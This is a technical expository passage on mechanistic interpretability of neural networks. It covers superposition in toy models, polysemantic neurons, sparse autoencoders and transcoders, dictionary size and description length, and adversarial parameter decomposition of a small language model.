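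If only A is active, with a value of 1, the readings before the bias and ReLU are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero as well, but reduces A to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks used a slight negative bias and made the directions longer to compensate.

The table shows each reading before and after adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU.

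| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 → 0.69 | 0.31 → 0 | −0.81 → 0 | −0.81 → 0 | 0.31 → 0 |
| A and B | 1.31 → 1.00 | 1.31 → 1.00 | −0.50 → 0 | −1.62 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 → 0 | 0.62 → 0.31 | 0.19 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |

Two active neighbours strengthen each other, and with this bias their outputs happen to be exactly right. When A and C are both active, they almost cancel each other, and both raise the output for B, which lies between them. The network's output then includes B, which is absent, and omits both features that are present.

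This failure is tolerable because it is rare. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon when five equally important features were each active 5% of the time. At that rate, two or more features are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each were active half the time.

The same reasoning suggests that features that never occur together should share neurons, because their signals cannot mix. The experiments did find that networks tended to give such features overlapping representations. This may be why a polysemantic neuron often responds to unrelated things. For example, an image network can use one neuron for both cat faces and the fronts of cars with little loss if photographs seldom show both.

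Superposition also damages other helpful properties. The reading of B depends on whether A and C are both active, so B no longer has a meaning independent of other features. The overlap of 0.31 between A and B looks like a connection in the matrix, although the two features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such entries interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to moving from an explanation of one example to an explanation that holds across inputs.

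In larger toy networks, Elhage and colleagues also found features arranged in triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, with abrupt changes from one arrangement to another. They suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model. The explanation of why rare features share dimensions doesn't depend on these shapes.

### Why the choice of axes matters

If A points along the first axis of the two-dimensional space, the first hidden number is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A reviewer who inspected only that number would find that it is nonzero for all five. But there is no reason to inspect either axis of this hidden layer over any other direction. Rotating the whole pentagon by any angle changes both hidden numbers, but the output stays the same because the overlaps in WᵀW do not change.

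When the hidden layer has a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, the axes on which the function acts are no longer interchangeable with other directions. For example, if two hidden neurons receive totals of 1 and −1, a ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45°, it becomes 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns the original 1 and −1. The rotation therefore changes what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and use the word "neuron" only for these axes.

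The ReLU also favors lining features up with neurons, because it can switch off a feature that has its own neuron without affecting any other feature. If a feature is spread over two neurons, the ReLU acts on each neuron's total input, which may include other features.

Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a toy network gives that layer a privileged basis. In an experiment with such a network, many neurons each represented a single feature, and a person could read their meaning directly from the weight matrix W. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, meaning that they represented several features. A privileged basis therefore encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

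That network barely needed its hidden ReLU and learned to bypass it where possible, so Elhage and colleagues also tried a task that requires one. The network had to output the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons, so the network's 40 neurons were enough for only 20 of its 100 features. Each neuron represented one feature when the features were often active, but when they were rarely active, neurons represented multiple features and the network approximated the absolute value for more features than it had neurons.

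Many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, while its weaker activations have a mixture of causes. A similar pattern in real networks would help explain why people's accuracy fell when Zimmermann and colleagues chose photographs with less extreme activations for the image-matching task.

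### Other reasons why neurons mix concepts

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features, each with its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and a reviewer who found the right axes could separate them perfectly. No choice of axes can perfectly separate five features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlapping feature directions from which the feature values can still be recovered, rather than by how neurons respond.

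Features may also share a neuron by accident, even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues, citing Lecomte and colleagues (2024), write that the random weights at the start of training can place several features on one neuron. Noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep them there.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also reports polysemantic neurons in a network with fewer features than neurons, and explains them by counting the possible arrangements. If each feature uses a group of neurons, there are many more ways to choose groups that overlap than groups that do not. For example, if three features each use two of six neurons, each feature has 15 possible pairs. That gives 3,375 combinations, of which only 90 have no overlap. Training is therefore likely to end in an overlapping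 arrangement, even though the network has enough neurons to keep the features separate.

Some neurons only look polysemantic. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) consider a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about lenders and in texts about rivers. The neuron could represent two compressed concepts, or it could respond to the word itself. They measured how much activations overlap for the same word with different meanings and for different words with the same meaning. The overlap was consistently larger for the same word, in language models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

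The shared word form affected at most 1% of activation dimensions, so it is unlikely to account for most mixing. But removing it made edits to a model's knowledge more selective. Between 18% and 36% of the features found by sparse autoencoders also blended different senses of a word.

These causes have different remedies. A rotated layer needs only better axes, and the "bank" neuron may need only a better description. If neurons share features by accident, a different training run or penalty might separate them without hurting performance. With superposition, giving each feature its own neuron requires more neurons or fewer features. The causes are also hard to tell apart afterwards because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, dictionary-learning methods such as sparse autoencoders can recover readable features even without superposition.

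### Computing with shared neurons

The pentagon network only stores features and reads them back. Most layers also have to compute something new, which is harder to do in superposition. Shi and colleagues compare the two using results by Adler and Shavit (2024). If only a few features are active at a time, the number of on-off features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. The computing task is to report whether both features in each of many chosen pairs are active. A network with a fixed number of layers that can be set up for any list of pairs can handle only on the order of m²/log m pairs. This limit applies to networks that must be this adaptable, and a network built for one particular function may need less width.

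Researchers have disputed whether training produces computation in superposition. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. It did better than a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that its neurons were computing in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a flaw in the setup. A path that carried the inputs around the hidden layer leaked a little of each input into the others. In effect, the training target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leakage, and the neurons were mostly fitting that leakage. When the researchers removed M, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as training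 continued without it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later obtained a more convincing example in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had worked on both earlier studies. The two researchers removed the leaking path and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Four errors of 0.5 add up to the same total as a single error of 1 when squared, but to only a quarter of it when raised to the fourth power. The new measure therefore favours moderate errors on all features over large errors on some.

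When trained on squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and a network that handles only half of them had 28 times its loss. Each feature activated five to seven particular neurons, and each neuron responded to ten to twelve features. The outputs were somewhat too small, which limits how much an active feature affects the outputs of inactive ones.

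To test whether these groups of neurons identify the features, the researchers moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tried, the second feature's output was the strongest. So the set of active neurons determines the feature, and the strength of their activations carries its value. Knowing only which neurons are on or off would be enough to identify the active feature but not to predict the output.

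Inspecting any one of the 50 neurons would reveal ten to twelve unrelated features. Yet Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could describe the network compactly with a list of each feature's group of neurons and three numbers: one weight for neurons inside the group, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. A network rebuilt from that description had only 1.13 times the loss of the original. They couldn't fully explain the remaining variation in the weights, and they don't know whether the same kind of solution appears in deeper networks.

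Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments in which the same two researchers disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that later layers correct errors in specific features. Such correction would help a network compute in superposition across many layers, because interference would otherwise build up.

Being able to read a computed feature from a layer does not show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a suitable layer with random weights lets people read off, for every pair of inputs, whether both are on, even though the layer has learned nothing.

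## Choosing how large a piece to inspect

A reviewer can inspect a single weight, a whole layer or almost anything in between. Small components tend to have short descriptions, but a network has many of them and each explains very little. Large components are fewer, but most do several things at once. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey the components that researchers have tried. Their main question is whether a component causes the network's behaviour, which researchers test by ablating it or changing its value.

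### From a single weight to a circuit

In very small networks, a reviewer can learn a lot by reading single weights. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the first mechanistic study was arguably the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change during training. In that paper, Rumelhart and colleagues worked out the rule that each neuron and weight in a trained network encoded. Reading every weight is impractical when there are millions, and a weight between two polysemantic neurons has no single meaning. Some researchers therefore split weight matrices into subcomponents larger than a single weight.

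Neurons are easier to study because each activation is one number and a reviewer can go through the neurons one at a time. For example, one team found neurons responsible for trees or windows in an image-generating network, and confirmed this by switching them off and on. The main problem is that many neurons are polysemantic. Studying them in groups doesn't solve this, because each added neuron also has other meanings. A layer of 512 neurons also has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible groups. The channels of the residual stream are just as easy to list, but they have no built-in meaning.

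A learned feature is usually a weighted combination of activations, with weights that come from a separate program rather than the network. These features correspond to a single concept more often than neurons do. But a layer has infinitely many directions, so no search can try them all, and the result depends on the search method. A direction can also track a concept that the network never uses, so researchers still have to confirm its role by changing it. They may have to repeat the search if the network is trained further. Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions.

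A reviewer can learn from an attention head which words the network combines. Some heads specialise in grammar, and others connect words that refer to the same thing. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, so removing them one at a time is practical. But a head's output is a whole list of numbers, and Mueller and colleagues write that heads are almost always polysemantic. Removing a head can also mislead, because other heads sometimes compensate for the loss, which can make an important head seem to do nothing.

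A layer is a good place to start when researchers don't know where in the network a computation happens. A small network has so few layers that even slow methods can test them all, and knowing the right one can help researchers edit a fact the model has stored. But a layer represents many features and plays many roles, so changing it often has side effects. Finding that a layer matters also doesn't explain how it stores or uses the information.

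A circuit can explain how a behaviour arises, but it is the hardest unit to find. According to Mueller and colleagues, no automatic method can search all the possible circuits of a large network. A circuit is also only as readable as its components, so a reviewer who finds a circuit of polysemantic neurons still has to interpret those neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A popular way to find learned features is to train a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The input x is the list of 512 activations at one token. The autoencoder calculates an activation for each of the n features in its dictionary, then uses these to rebuild the input:

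f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x' = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here W is a matrix of weights, b and c are lists of biases, and f is the list of feature activations. Each d is a feature's direction. It has length 1 and describes the pattern of neuron activations that the feature stands for. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. After training, the reviewer checks which inputs activate each feature and how its direction affects the network's output.

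The autoencoder can recover thousands of feature activations from 512 numbers because nearly all of the activations are zero, as in the toy models of superposition. Stronger methods exist for this problem, but Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple one, partly because a stronger method might find features that the network itself cannot access.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the penalty also makes the active features weaker than they should be. If a single feature has a true value of 1 and the autoencoder gives it the value f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, f would be 0.9. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep the k largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero.

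A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, again with few active features. The loss is the squared difference between its output and the layer's, plus a penalty on feature activity. Whereas a sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents at one point, a transcoder approximates the layer's computation in a form people can read. This makes it easier to trace a circuit through the layer, and researchers have used transcoders to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. However, a transcoder could produce nearly the same outputs as the layer through a different computation.

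### Comparing features with neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features. They examined one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely, and excluded 460 of those features because they were almost never active.

To compare features with neurons, the researchers had a single annotator, one of the paper's authors, rate both without knowing which was which. He gave higher ratings when he was confident in an explanation, when it was specific, and when it matched both the activating texts and the effect on the model's predictions. Because the examples that activate a component most strongly can mislead, the researchers divided each component's range of activation into equal intervals, and he rated each interval separately.

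One person rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he could not guess what the typical neuron represented. The researchers considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it rests on one person's judgement of one small model.

Two other results also suggest that features are easier to understand than neurons. The researchers had a language model read each description and predict which tokens the component would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. They also examined a few features in detail, including one for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated this feature, rising to 98% when the feature was strongly active. No neuron responded to Arabic in a similar way.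 Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and it appeared in just one of them.

The features did not capture everything in the layer. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's usual improvement to its predictions. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models, with less favourable results. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tested more than 600 of them and asked whether the features that account for most of the activation are as readable as the rest. This matters because the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of all activation, in dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features. A language model read a feature's description and ranked three texts by how strongly they would activate the feature. The model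 got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of activation and 64.1% for the others, compared with one time in six for guessing. The gap is small and did not appear in two of the seven designs, but ideally the features with the largest share would be more readable than the rest.

The same quarter of features also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature. In one autoencoder, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were almost never active together, so a reviewer who looked only at the activating texts would give them different names. But adding either feature's direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way. The judges in this study were language models, so the study doesn't show how a person would rate these features.

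### Larger dictionaries and narrower features

Whoever trains a sparse autoencoder chooses how many features it has, and this affects what the features mean. Bricken and colleagues found that an autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features there were three, for letters, digits and encoded text, and with 16,384 there were many more. This is called feature splitting, and it also happened with ordinary words. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing split into several, including one for machine learning that predicts words like "classifier" and another for abstract algebra that predicts words like "subgroup". One large autoencoder had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the".

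Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would reveal an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries merge similar ones. If so, choosing the wrong size would matter little, because a small dictionary would still give a fair summary of the true features. Anthropic, the AI company where they worked, described the number of features as a "knob" for adjusting the resolution at which researchers see the model.

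Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives the correct units. They wanted a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and compared them in two ways.

First, they took features from a larger dictionary and added them one at a time to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing information, and if it got worse, the new feature duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features tended to improve the reconstruction, so small dictionaries leave out some features rather than just giving a coarser view of the same ones.

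In the second test, the researchers checked whether the features of a large dictionary have parts. They trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features instead of on a network's activations. It described each direction as a combination of about four entries from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E, among others. Given these descriptions, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

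The sparsity penalty helps explain why large dictionaries contain such combinations. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, and both are active with strength 1. As two features, they add 2λ to the loss. A single "blue square" feature, with a direction halfway between them, needs an activation of only √2 to give the same reconstruction, so it adds about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, the autoencoder would need nine combined features instead of six separate ones, but a large dictionary has room for them.

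Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and advised researchers to try several sizes for each task. Their evidence that small dictionaries miss features seems stronger than their evidence that large ones contain compound features. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The direction for Einstein might resemble those for scientists and Germany because they all make similar words more likely, even if the network represents Einstein as a single unit.

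### Counting the bits in a description

We can also compare dictionaries by the length of the descriptions they give. Suppose a reviewer wants to tell a colleague which features are active on one token, and both already know the full list of labels. If k of n features are active, there are C(n, k) possible combinations, and naming the right one takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

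Naming which 200 of 10,000 features are active takes about 1,400 bits, while naming which 50 of 100,000 are active takes about 620. The larger dictionary gives a much shorter description of each token, but the reviewer has to learn ten times as many labels. If each label takes 100 bits to write down, the extra 90,000 labels take 9 million bits. At a saving of about 790 bits per token, the larger dictionary makes the total description shorter only after about 11,000 tokens. But a reviewer who can look up labels as needed would read only 50 labels to understand a single token, instead of 200.

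*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applied this idea to sparse autoencoders and also counted the bits needed to record the strength of each active feature. For an autoencoder on GPT-2, the total was 1,405 bits per token. Its closeness to the figure of 1,400 above is a coincidence. Writing out GPT-2's 768 activations with the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text, so that only one is active at a time. For texts of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need about 10⁴⁷ entries. Naming the active entry would take 156 bits, exactly as many as writing out the ten tokens, so the one-entry description would only repeat the input.

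A larger dictionary does not necessarily have fewer active features. The table shows four of the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2, all with the same penalty.

| Features in the dictionary | Active on an average token | Reconstruction error | Bits to name the active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | about 200 |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | about 370 |
| 24,576 | 43 | 1.33 | about 450 |
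| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | about 550 |

Here the extra features made the reconstruction more accurate, and the descriptions became longer. To compare description lengths fairly, we have to hold the error constant. *Interpretability as Compression* notes that, at a fixed error, fewer active features usually require a larger dictionary. It recommends autoencoders that are sparse, but not too sparse.

The shortest description may use blocks of several directions rather than single directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studied DINOv3, an image network, using such blocks as features. Description length included the bits for the dictionary itself, spread over all the tokens it describes, and for the remaining error. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four directions. This fits with the circle of weekdays, which a reviewer would find hard to recognise from one direction at a time.

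But a short description may not be readable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures in bits how concise an explanation is, and conciseness is only one of the virtues an explanation can have. Bricken and colleagues hoped to choose their autoencoders by a similar measure, the total information in the autoencoder and the data. They dropped this measure because it did not generally match how interpretable the features seemed. Autoencoders with hundreds of active features per token sometimes scored better on it than sparser ones.

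### Whether networks have a natural unit

*Zoom In* called features the fundamental units of neural networks, and the search for a correct dictionary assumes something similar. The best evidence for this view is that the same features appear in different networks. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found a feature for Arabic script whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature in the first. Neither feature corresponded to a neuron, so the match doesn't come from how the two networks arranged their neurons. However, both networks learned from the same data, and the similar features might reflect the structure of that data more than a natural division of the network. As a partial check, the researchers shuffled the weights of the first transformer and trained an autoencoder on the result. They found many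 features for single tokens but could interpret few of the others, so training must have added something.

Even if there is an ideal set of features, a researcher needs to know how fine its distinctions are. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a set with too few features misses some concepts or makes them share a feature, while a set with too many has some features that are never active or duplicate others. But this defines the right number only once someone has chosen the concepts and their level of detail. A list that includes every breed of dog needs more features than one that includes only "dog".

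Mueller and colleagues think the best unit depends on the researcher's goal. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour and has no idea how it works should start with small units such as learned features. Someone testing a specific hypothesis, such as that the model stores whether one number is larger than another, may do better to search for a group of directions that stores this information. If the aim is only to find where something happens, neurons, heads or whole layers may be enough. They also think that better units almost certainly remain undiscovered.

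In an online reply to *Zoom In*, one reader used Conway's Game of Life to raise a more basic objection to studying small parts. The game has a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. It is easy to predict a cell's next state from these rules. But with a random starting pattern, there is no obvious way to predict whether a cell will be alive after a million steps without simulating the roughly 4 trillion cells that could affect it. A reviewer could therefore understand every component perfectly and still be unable to predict what the whole system will do.

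Other readers replied that the game does contain larger units. Some patterns of cells stay the same or repeat, and someone who knows them can predict much more. A glider, for example, is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who recognizes one can predict, without checking each cell, that it will move 100 cells diagonally in 400 steps if nothing gets in its way. The glider is therefore the best unit for predicting that far ahead, although the cell is still the best unit for predicting the next step.

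Not every computation has such patterns. In a reply, one reader gave the example of SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose designers avoided any structure that would allow a shortcut. The reader argued that trained networks are unlikely to be like this, because they learn from a world full of recurring objects and would reflect its structure. This is a good reason to expect networks to contain units larger than a weight or a neuron, but a reviewer would still not know how large those units are, or whether the same ones will serve for every question.

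## Splitting a trained network's weights into simple subcomponents

A transcoder can imitate a layer through a different computation, so a reviewer who understands the transcoder's features may still be wrong about the layer. Parameter decomposition instead splits each of the network's own weight matrices into simpler matrices that add up to the original, so any selection of the pieces is still a possible set of weights for the same network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this to every layer of a small language model. Earlier work had covered only toy networks and single layers.

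### Rank-one subcomponents

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers, x, into another. Parameter decomposition writes the matrix as a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each term is a subcomponent, a matrix built from a list v with one entry per input and a list u with one entry per output. The weight from input j to output i is entry j of v times entry i of u. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. The subcomponent multiplies x by v, entry by entry, adds up the results, and outputs u multiplied by that sum. It therefore reads one direction (v) and writes one direction (u). A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights, but each of its subcomponents can be specified with 1,536 numbers.

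The four weights into the hidden layer of the XOR network are all 1, so they form a single subcomponent with u = (1, 1) and v = (1, 1). A reviewer can describe all four weights in one sentence: the subcomponent counts the inputs that are on and sends that count to both hidden neurons.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which is useful when features are in superposition. In the pentagon network, W has only two rows, but it splits naturally into five subcomponents. Each one reads a single feature and writes that feature's direction.

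### What it means for an input to need a subcomponent

A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, most of which would produce meaningless pieces. The method looks for a split in which the network needs only a few subcomponents for each input. The network doesn't need a subcomponent for a given input if removing it, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.

The XOR network shows why partial removal matters. When both inputs are on, the correct output is 0. If we remove the subcomponent that counts the inputs, both hidden neurons are inactive and the output is still 0. If we halve it instead, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output is 1. Removing the subcomponent completely would therefore not reveal that the network uses it when both inputs are on.

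Removing all the supposedly unneeded parts at once is also too weak a test. Suppose part A adds 5 to a token's score and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unneeded in a test that only removes them together. But removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as needed.

Parts that explain nothing could get a perfect result on the weaker test. Suppose a network has a single weight of 3 and a training set of four inputs. We make up one part for each input, each with a weight of 3, and add a fifth part with a weight of −9, so that the five parts add up to 3, as they should. We then declare that each input needs only its own part. If we remove the other four together, a weight of 3 remains and the output is correct. The parts pass the test, even though they are just a lookup table of the training inputs. The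 lookup table fails if we remove only the fifth part, because the remaining weights add up to 12.

Under the stricter rule, the output must stay roughly the same whichever unneeded parts we remove. This rule also lets people combine explanations of different inputs. If one input needs the first part and another needs the second, a network with both parts should handle both inputs. But in the lookup table, those two parts add up to 6, so both outputs are twice as large as they should be.

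### From the first method to the adversarial one

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each part was a full set of weights for the network, so a hundred parts took up a hundred times the network's memory. For each input, the method estimated how much every part mattered and kept a fixed number of the most important ones.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed both the parts and the way of choosing them. They considered the estimates of importance unreliable, and the original method worked only if researchers guessed in advance how many parts an input needs. Their version uses rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory. It also trains a separate function to predict the importance g of each subcomponent for a given input, from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (fully needed). During training,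 the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Training rewards masked networks that give the same output as the original and penalises high values of g. In toy networks, the method recovered the mechanisms that the researchers already knew were there.

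Christensen (2025) applied the stochastic method to small transformers, finding the expected attention heads in a toy transformer trained to continue repeated patterns and also splitting one layer of GPT-2. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody using the stochastic method had tested it with masks chosen to do as much damage as possible.

Random masks test the typical case and can easily miss the worst one. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, they could still find masks that made its predictions worse than random ones. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore adds an adversary, a program that adjusts r step by step to make the masked network's output as different as possible from the original's. The adversary can damage only subcomponents that the importance function has marked as at least partly unneeded.

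### The five losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

loss = β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₃ + β₄L₄ + β₅L₅

Let N be the number of text positions in a batch, and let s be the sum of gᵖ over those positions for one subcomponent. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings s closer to a count of the positions that need the subcomponent.

- L₁ measures how far the masked network's predictions are from the original's when the adversary chooses the masks.
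- L₂ measures the same thing with random masks.
- L₃ is the sum of s over all subcomponents, divided by N. It favours using few subcomponents at each position.
- L₄ is the sum of s × log₂(1 + s) over all subcomponents, divided by N. It adds an extra penalty for subcomponents that many positions need.
- L₅ is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

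The first two losses use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original network gives each possible next token a probability P and the masked network gives it Q, the divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all tokens. It is 0 when the predictions are identical.

The fourth loss discourages one rank-one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose one circuit reads direction a, another reads direction b, and both write to direction u. Their weights add up to uaᵀ + ubᵀ = u(a + b)ᵀ, which is still rank-one. If each job comes up at four positions in a batch, and never at the same ones, the sum in L₃ is 8 whether or not the jobs share a subcomponent. The sum in L₄ is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, for a shared subcomponent and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6, for two separate ones, so adding L₄ makes training favour separating the jobs.

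Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical example with 64 circuits in layers of only 21 neurons, where eight circuits at a time could merge in this way. They also saw signs of this in practice, where some subcomponents seemed to do one job when the number they read was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative. They don't claim that their penalty is the best remedy, and they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

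The function that predicts importance is a large neural network. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model it was trained on. A reviewer can read a subcomponent's weights without understanding this function, but has to rely on it to know which subcomponents the model needs for a given input.

### A language model split into subcomponents

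The language model is a transformer with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters, trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. The researchers split the 24 weight matrices in its attention and neuron layers. These matrices contain about 28 million of the parameters. The researchers left out the matrices that convert tokens into the residual stream and back.

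They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but training left only 9,972 in use. On average, a text position needs 205 of these, or about 2%.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed at an average position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Many subcomponents in the second layer's attention have roles that are easy to describe. One responds to "and", "or" and "but", another to line breaks, and another to words that place something in time, such as "December" and "2002". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short labels for about 10,000 subcomponents, using up to 30 example texts for each.

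The labels are not always right. For example, two subcomponents respond mainly to tokens just after the start of a text, but their labels don't mention this. The researchers themselves also could not interpret at least one subcomponent. It seemed to be active between some pair of opening and closing marks, but they couldn't tell which marks.

A subcomponent can also activate strongly at a position where the output does not depend on it. One subcomponent in the second layer activates on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is". A reviewer who looked only at what activates this subcomponent would expect it to matter in "she is" as well, where it usually has no effect.

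One mechanism may involve several subcomponents in different matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group subcomponents that are often needed together. They rarely used the groups, because they could usually understand each subcomponent by itself.

### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers used intruder detection to compare their subcomponents with the features of transcoders trained on the same network. They gave a language model several texts that activated a subcomponent or feature and one that did not, and asked it to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

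Scores improved drastically when the researchers counted a subcomponent as active only if its importance value was at least 0.1. With this cut-off, subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate each layer separately. They did better than transcoders trained to preserve the whole network's output, a method closer to how the subcomponents were trained.

The cut-off seems reasonable, because ignoring the low values hardly changed the network's predictions. But nothing in the test suggests that people would find subcomponents easier to understand than ordinary transcoder features. The main advantage of subcomponents, if they have one, is that they are closer to what the network computes.

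In one comparison, researchers trained transcoders to preserve the whole network's output while each transcoder received the original network's activations. With those inputs, replacing all four neuron layers with transcoders raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.18. When each one instead received activations already altered by earlier transcoders, the same transcoders raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition tested. So the best transcoders did better than the subcomponents under the conditions they were trained for, but they had not learned an imitation of each layer that carried over to other conditions.

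Feature splitting was also much less of a problem. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens in each run. The number of active transcoder features, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The rule about removing parts in any combination would lead one to expect the stable number of subcomponents. If training split one mechanism into many near-copies, the masks would often leave several of them on at once, and their combined output would be too large.

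A second test compared the output directions of features or subcomponents between smaller and larger versions of each method. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features per layer, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000 per layer. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest. This figure may be low partly because the decompositions don't resemble each other much in general.

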